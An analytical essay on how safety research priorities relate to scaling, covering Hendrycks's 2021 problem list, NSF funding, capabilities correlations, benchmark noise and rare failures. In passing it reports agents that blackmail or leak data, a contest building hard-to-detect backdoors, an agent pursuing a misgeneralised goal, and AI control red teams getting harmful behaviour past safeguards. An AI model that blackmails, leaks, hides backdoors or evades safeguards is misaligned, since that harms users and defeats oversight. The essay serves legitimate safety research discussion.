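The evidence on regulation is mixed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Researchers have no reliable defence against either, so lawmakers didn't wait for ready-made methods. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published a year later, is more specific and gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and training models to refuse certain requests. This fits the idea that available methods make rules easier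 to act on, but it doesn't show that the methods made the rules stricter.

### Did the list change what people worked on?

Hendrycks and colleagues expected to be wrong about some problems. They wrote that safety would depend on a large and capable research community whichever problems turned out to matter most. If the list helped build such a community, even including problems that scaling later solved could have reduced risk.

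Hendrycks did a lot to spread the list's ideas. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* describes an eight-week online course he designed for people who already knew deep learning. Its main topics were robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety and the basics of existential risk. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* mentions a summer programme, ML Safety Scholars, whose students helped improve the material. The course left out research areas without an experimental ML component, so it spread the list's preference for experiments as well as its headings. It could make the field larger only if students went on to do safety research they wouldn't otherwise have done.

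The clearest sign of influence beyond Hendrycks's own teaching is a grant programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on safe ML systems. It begins by describing AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and enter high-stakes settings, almost the same wording as the 2021 list's abstract. Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, contributed $5 million.

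The call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the programme after a year of negotiation, says it excluded research with high "capabilities externalities", the term Hendrycks and Mazeika use. So NSF had adopted a version of the argument about scaling more than a year before Ren and colleagues measured any correlations.

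But the call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, perhaps because NSF funds computer security through other programmes. This left out the part of robustness where targeted defences have mattered most.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. One team planned to detect data unlike anything a model was trained on, another to monitor robots and step in when necessary, and a third to test driving software with rare but realistic situations. These topics closely match the list's sections on long-tail events and anomaly detection. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous systems, and only two are mainly about generative AI.

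The similar wording suggests that the list influenced the programme, but it doesn't show how much new research resulted. Some recipients may have planned similar work anyway. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work in grant applications, and that people tend to count anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. Counting grants or papers can therefore overstate the field's growth.

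Competitions also addressed the list's problems. Hendrycks helped organise the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, where some teams built hard-to-detect backdoors and others looked for them. This closely resembled a contest the list had proposed. The Center for AI Safety, which he directs, later offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks in its SafeBench competition. The categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, almost the same as the four pillars.

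Developers now use methods for several of the listed problems, including classifiers against jailbreaks and tests for dangerous capabilities. Adoption is therefore one of the better-supported steps in the theory. It is much harder to show that developers adopted these methods because of the list. They had their own reasons to stop misuse, and RLHF was already several years old in 2021. Two of the list's authors worked on such problems inside companies, Schulman on ChatGPT and Carlini on finding software flaws with Claude, so some influence may have come through people changing jobs or projects rather than through the paper.

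### The bitter lesson for safety research

If scaling solves some safety problems, a larger community can still waste its effort on them. Ren and colleagues base their advice on an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that general methods that make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. The version for safety research runs roughly as follows:

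1. Computing power will keep growing, and general capability with it.
2. If a safety property rises with general capability among current models, it will probably improve in more capable ones, even if current models do badly.
3. Safety researchers have limited time, money and compute.
4. Their effort does the most good where improvement wouldn't happen without it.
5. They should therefore concentrate on problems that have low or negative capabilities correlations, and leave the others to capability researchers.

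adamk and colleagues add that the third premise could become much more important in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. Safety researchers might then have only a small compute budget and little time to agree on how to use it.

The argument fills a gap in the 2021 list, which judged how neglected a problem was by how much research leading conferences published on it. The group of problems containing calibration, truthfulness and honesty got the top mark for importance and a middle mark for neglect. Paper counts could not show that general scaling would soon raise truthfulness scores.

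Results from agents support the idea that capability research improves some properties but not others. Wang and colleagues found that a combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated at +0.60 with success at agent tasks, but at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference between the two correlations has a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* also finds that fine-tuning agents for safety reduced their vulnerability substantially more than scaling alone would predict. Researchers who want agents to behave better therefore have good reason to work on safety directly rather than wait for the next model.

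Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that advice about where one more researcher would do the most good becomes bad if everyone follows it, because neglected problems become crowded. That warning applies here too. Someone also has to keep checking whether the problems left to scaling are going away.

### When waiting costs too much

Scaling may solve a problem eventually, but the problem can do a lot of harm first. If research would solve it sooner,

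harm avoided = harm per year × (years until scaling solves it − years until research solves it)

Suppose one flaw causes 10 units of harm a year, and scaling would fix it in six years but research could fix it in two. Research would prevent 40 units of harm. A second flaw causes 4 units a year, and scaling won't fix it within 20 years, but research would fix it in 12. Research on the second flaw would prevent 32 units over the 20 years, so working on the first is the better choice, despite its higher capabilities correlation.

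A correlation with capability doesn't show how much harm will occur or when scaling will help. Its slope helps estimate the timing, but that also requires a forecast of how fast capability will grow. If capability grows very quickly, scaling will help sooner, which favours the bitter lesson. But rapid growth also leaves less time for testing safety methods, which the 2021 list describes as essential.

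### Correlations that safety research creates

Ren and colleagues count it as a success if a widely used defence makes robustness rise with capability. The resulting correlation would look the same as one that came from scaling alone, and under their rule, researchers would move on to other problems.

Moving on makes sense only while developers keep using the defence. A country that stops vaccinating because measles has disappeared will probably get measles back. Somebody has to maintain a safety technique, test it on new models and notice if a competitor has dropped it. A high correlation doesn't show how much work this takes.

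Adam Khoja hopes for training recipes that make every safety property improve with capability. If researchers found such a recipe, no problem would have a low correlation with capability, and the rule would leave safety researchers with nothing to do, even though they would still have to make sure the recipe kept working. A better question would be what would happen to a problem if safety research on it stopped, and a correlation among released models isn't enough to answer that.

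Correlations can also change on their own. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA scores were less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and they think it reasonable to expect the same change for sycophancy. If they are right, researchers who follow the rule now would work on a problem that scaling will soon help with. To avoid this, they would have to rely on forecasts of correlations, which are much less certain than measurements.

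### Low correlations that mean little

A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a capabilities correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Noise can also hide a strong link. For Pearson's correlation, and ignoring errors in the capabilities score,

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in safety scores that reflects real differences between models. With a true correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.25, the measured correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, right at the limit of what Ren and colleagues call low. If funders reward low correlations, the cheapest way to get one is to write a worse test. Makers of safety benchmarks should therefore also report how well a model's scores agree when it takes the test twice.

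Even a reliable test may measure something unimportant. Wang and colleagues checked whether three safety scores for agents predicted how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, after controlling for general capability. The correlations were +0.37 for recognising harmless records, +0.28 for resisting inserted instructions and +0.13 for not carrying out harmful tasks. With about 20 models, none is clearly different from zero. All three scores may still measure something useful, but there is little evidence that raising them would prevent blackmail.

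### Rising scores and rising risk

Safety scores can improve while accidents become more common. Suppose a system meets 1,000 dangerous situations a year, and three layers of protection each independently miss 20% of them. Together the layers let through 0.8%, or eight accidents. In a more capable successor, two layers miss only 10% and the third still misses 20%, so only 0.2% get through. But people use the successor far more, so it meets 10,000 dangerous situations a year and has 20 accidents.

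The accidents may also be more serious. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Ren and colleagues similarly point out that greater capability can improve truthfulness but also make malicious use more dangerous.

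This objection supports most of the bitter lesson's advice. If growth increases the danger, researchers have even more reason to work on what growth doesn't fix. But they also can't treat the problems that scaling has helped with as finished. A developer would need to compare the improvement with the increase in use and in the damage a failure could do.

### Failures too rare for a benchmark

The 2021 list was largely about extreme events, which ordinary tests rarely include. If a model passes n independent tests without a single failure, then with 95% confidence

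failure rate ≤ about 3/n

A model that passes all 1,000 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is least likely for events nobody has foreseen.

Current agent benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such failures. Of the 40 behavioural benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where agents can't do real damage. Few benchmarks weight severe failures more heavily than minor ones. A model can therefore improve its score by making fewer small mistakes while remaining just as likely to make a disastrous one.

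adamk and colleagues accept that a benchmark with a high correlation may fail to capture a property or show where it would part from capability. The second premise of their argument is therefore safest for common failures that tests measure well. For rare disasters, a high correlation is weak grounds for leaving the problem to scaling.

### The dispute with alignment theory

Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to ML safety research. By alignment theory they mean abstract arguments that go in several steps from a distant risk to a claim about how deep learning works. They don't object to all philosophy about AI, and they credit early theorists with the useful idea of corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

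Some theorists would reply that today's correlations don't address their main concern. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. In a small-scale example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end, because it had learned the wrong goal.

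A correlation between models tested in familiar conditions can't refute this argument, because the problem appears only when conditions change. But if no test on current models could count against the theorists' argument, researchers who follow it have no way to find out whether they are going in the wrong direction.

There is also little evidence that theoretical arguments predict correlations badly. Ren and colleagues compared arguments for and against each research area with the measurements, but Hendrycks wrote those arguments himself, and no group of theorists had recorded its predictions beforehand. Hendrycks's earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which relied largely on such arguments, did fairly well on moral decisions and adversaries but less well on forecasting. A fairer test would compare how accurately theorists and experimenters predict the correlations for the next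 generation of models.

### Solutions that improve with compute

*The Sweet Lesson*, a LessWrong post, accepts that safety researchers should work on problems scaling doesn't solve, and argues that the methods they develop should work better with more compute. One of its examples is debate between two AI systems, where a longer debate should give more confidence that honesty wins. Another is AI control, where one team tries to get harmful behaviour past another team's safeguards, and a longer contest should give a better estimate of the danger.

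The advice in *The Sweet Lesson* is compatible with the bitter lesson. A problem can have a low capabilities correlation today because nobody has yet found a way to turn compute into progress on it. Finding one would create the kind of link between safety and scale that Ren and colleagues want.

*The Sweet Lesson* also gives theory a role that experiments on current models can't fill alone. Theorists can work out what a method would do with unlimited compute, for example whether the best strategy in a debate is to be honest or to overwhelm the judge with confusing arguments. Experimenters can then check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions. Without such an analysis, researchers might not notice that a method that improves steadily with compute is approaching the wrong result.

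A commenter under the post offers RLHF as another method that improves with more compute, because larger reward models are harder to game. But training the chatbot itself for longer eventually lowers the true reward, so it matters which part of the system gets the extra compute.

Another commenter asks what is new here, since researchers already talk about "scalable" alignment. The reply is that scalable oversight isn't necessarily the same as reliably turning compute into alignment. Debate is meant to do both, but the second aim often goes unstated.

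Other writers also doubt that safety will take care of itself. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) lists first the opinion that it won't be "solved on its own". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) calls for ways to turn compute into better intent-following, honesty and monitoring. It doubts that a single clever idea is all that is missing, and disagrees with people who think AI systems are already aligned well enough to take over alignment research. Automated researchers have succeeded against well-characterised failures, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because people had already chosen the failures and built the tests.

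In the experiments on reasoning models, longer reasoning helped mainly where the model had a clear rule to follow. More compute may therefore improve safety mostly where people have already worked out and written down what the model should do.
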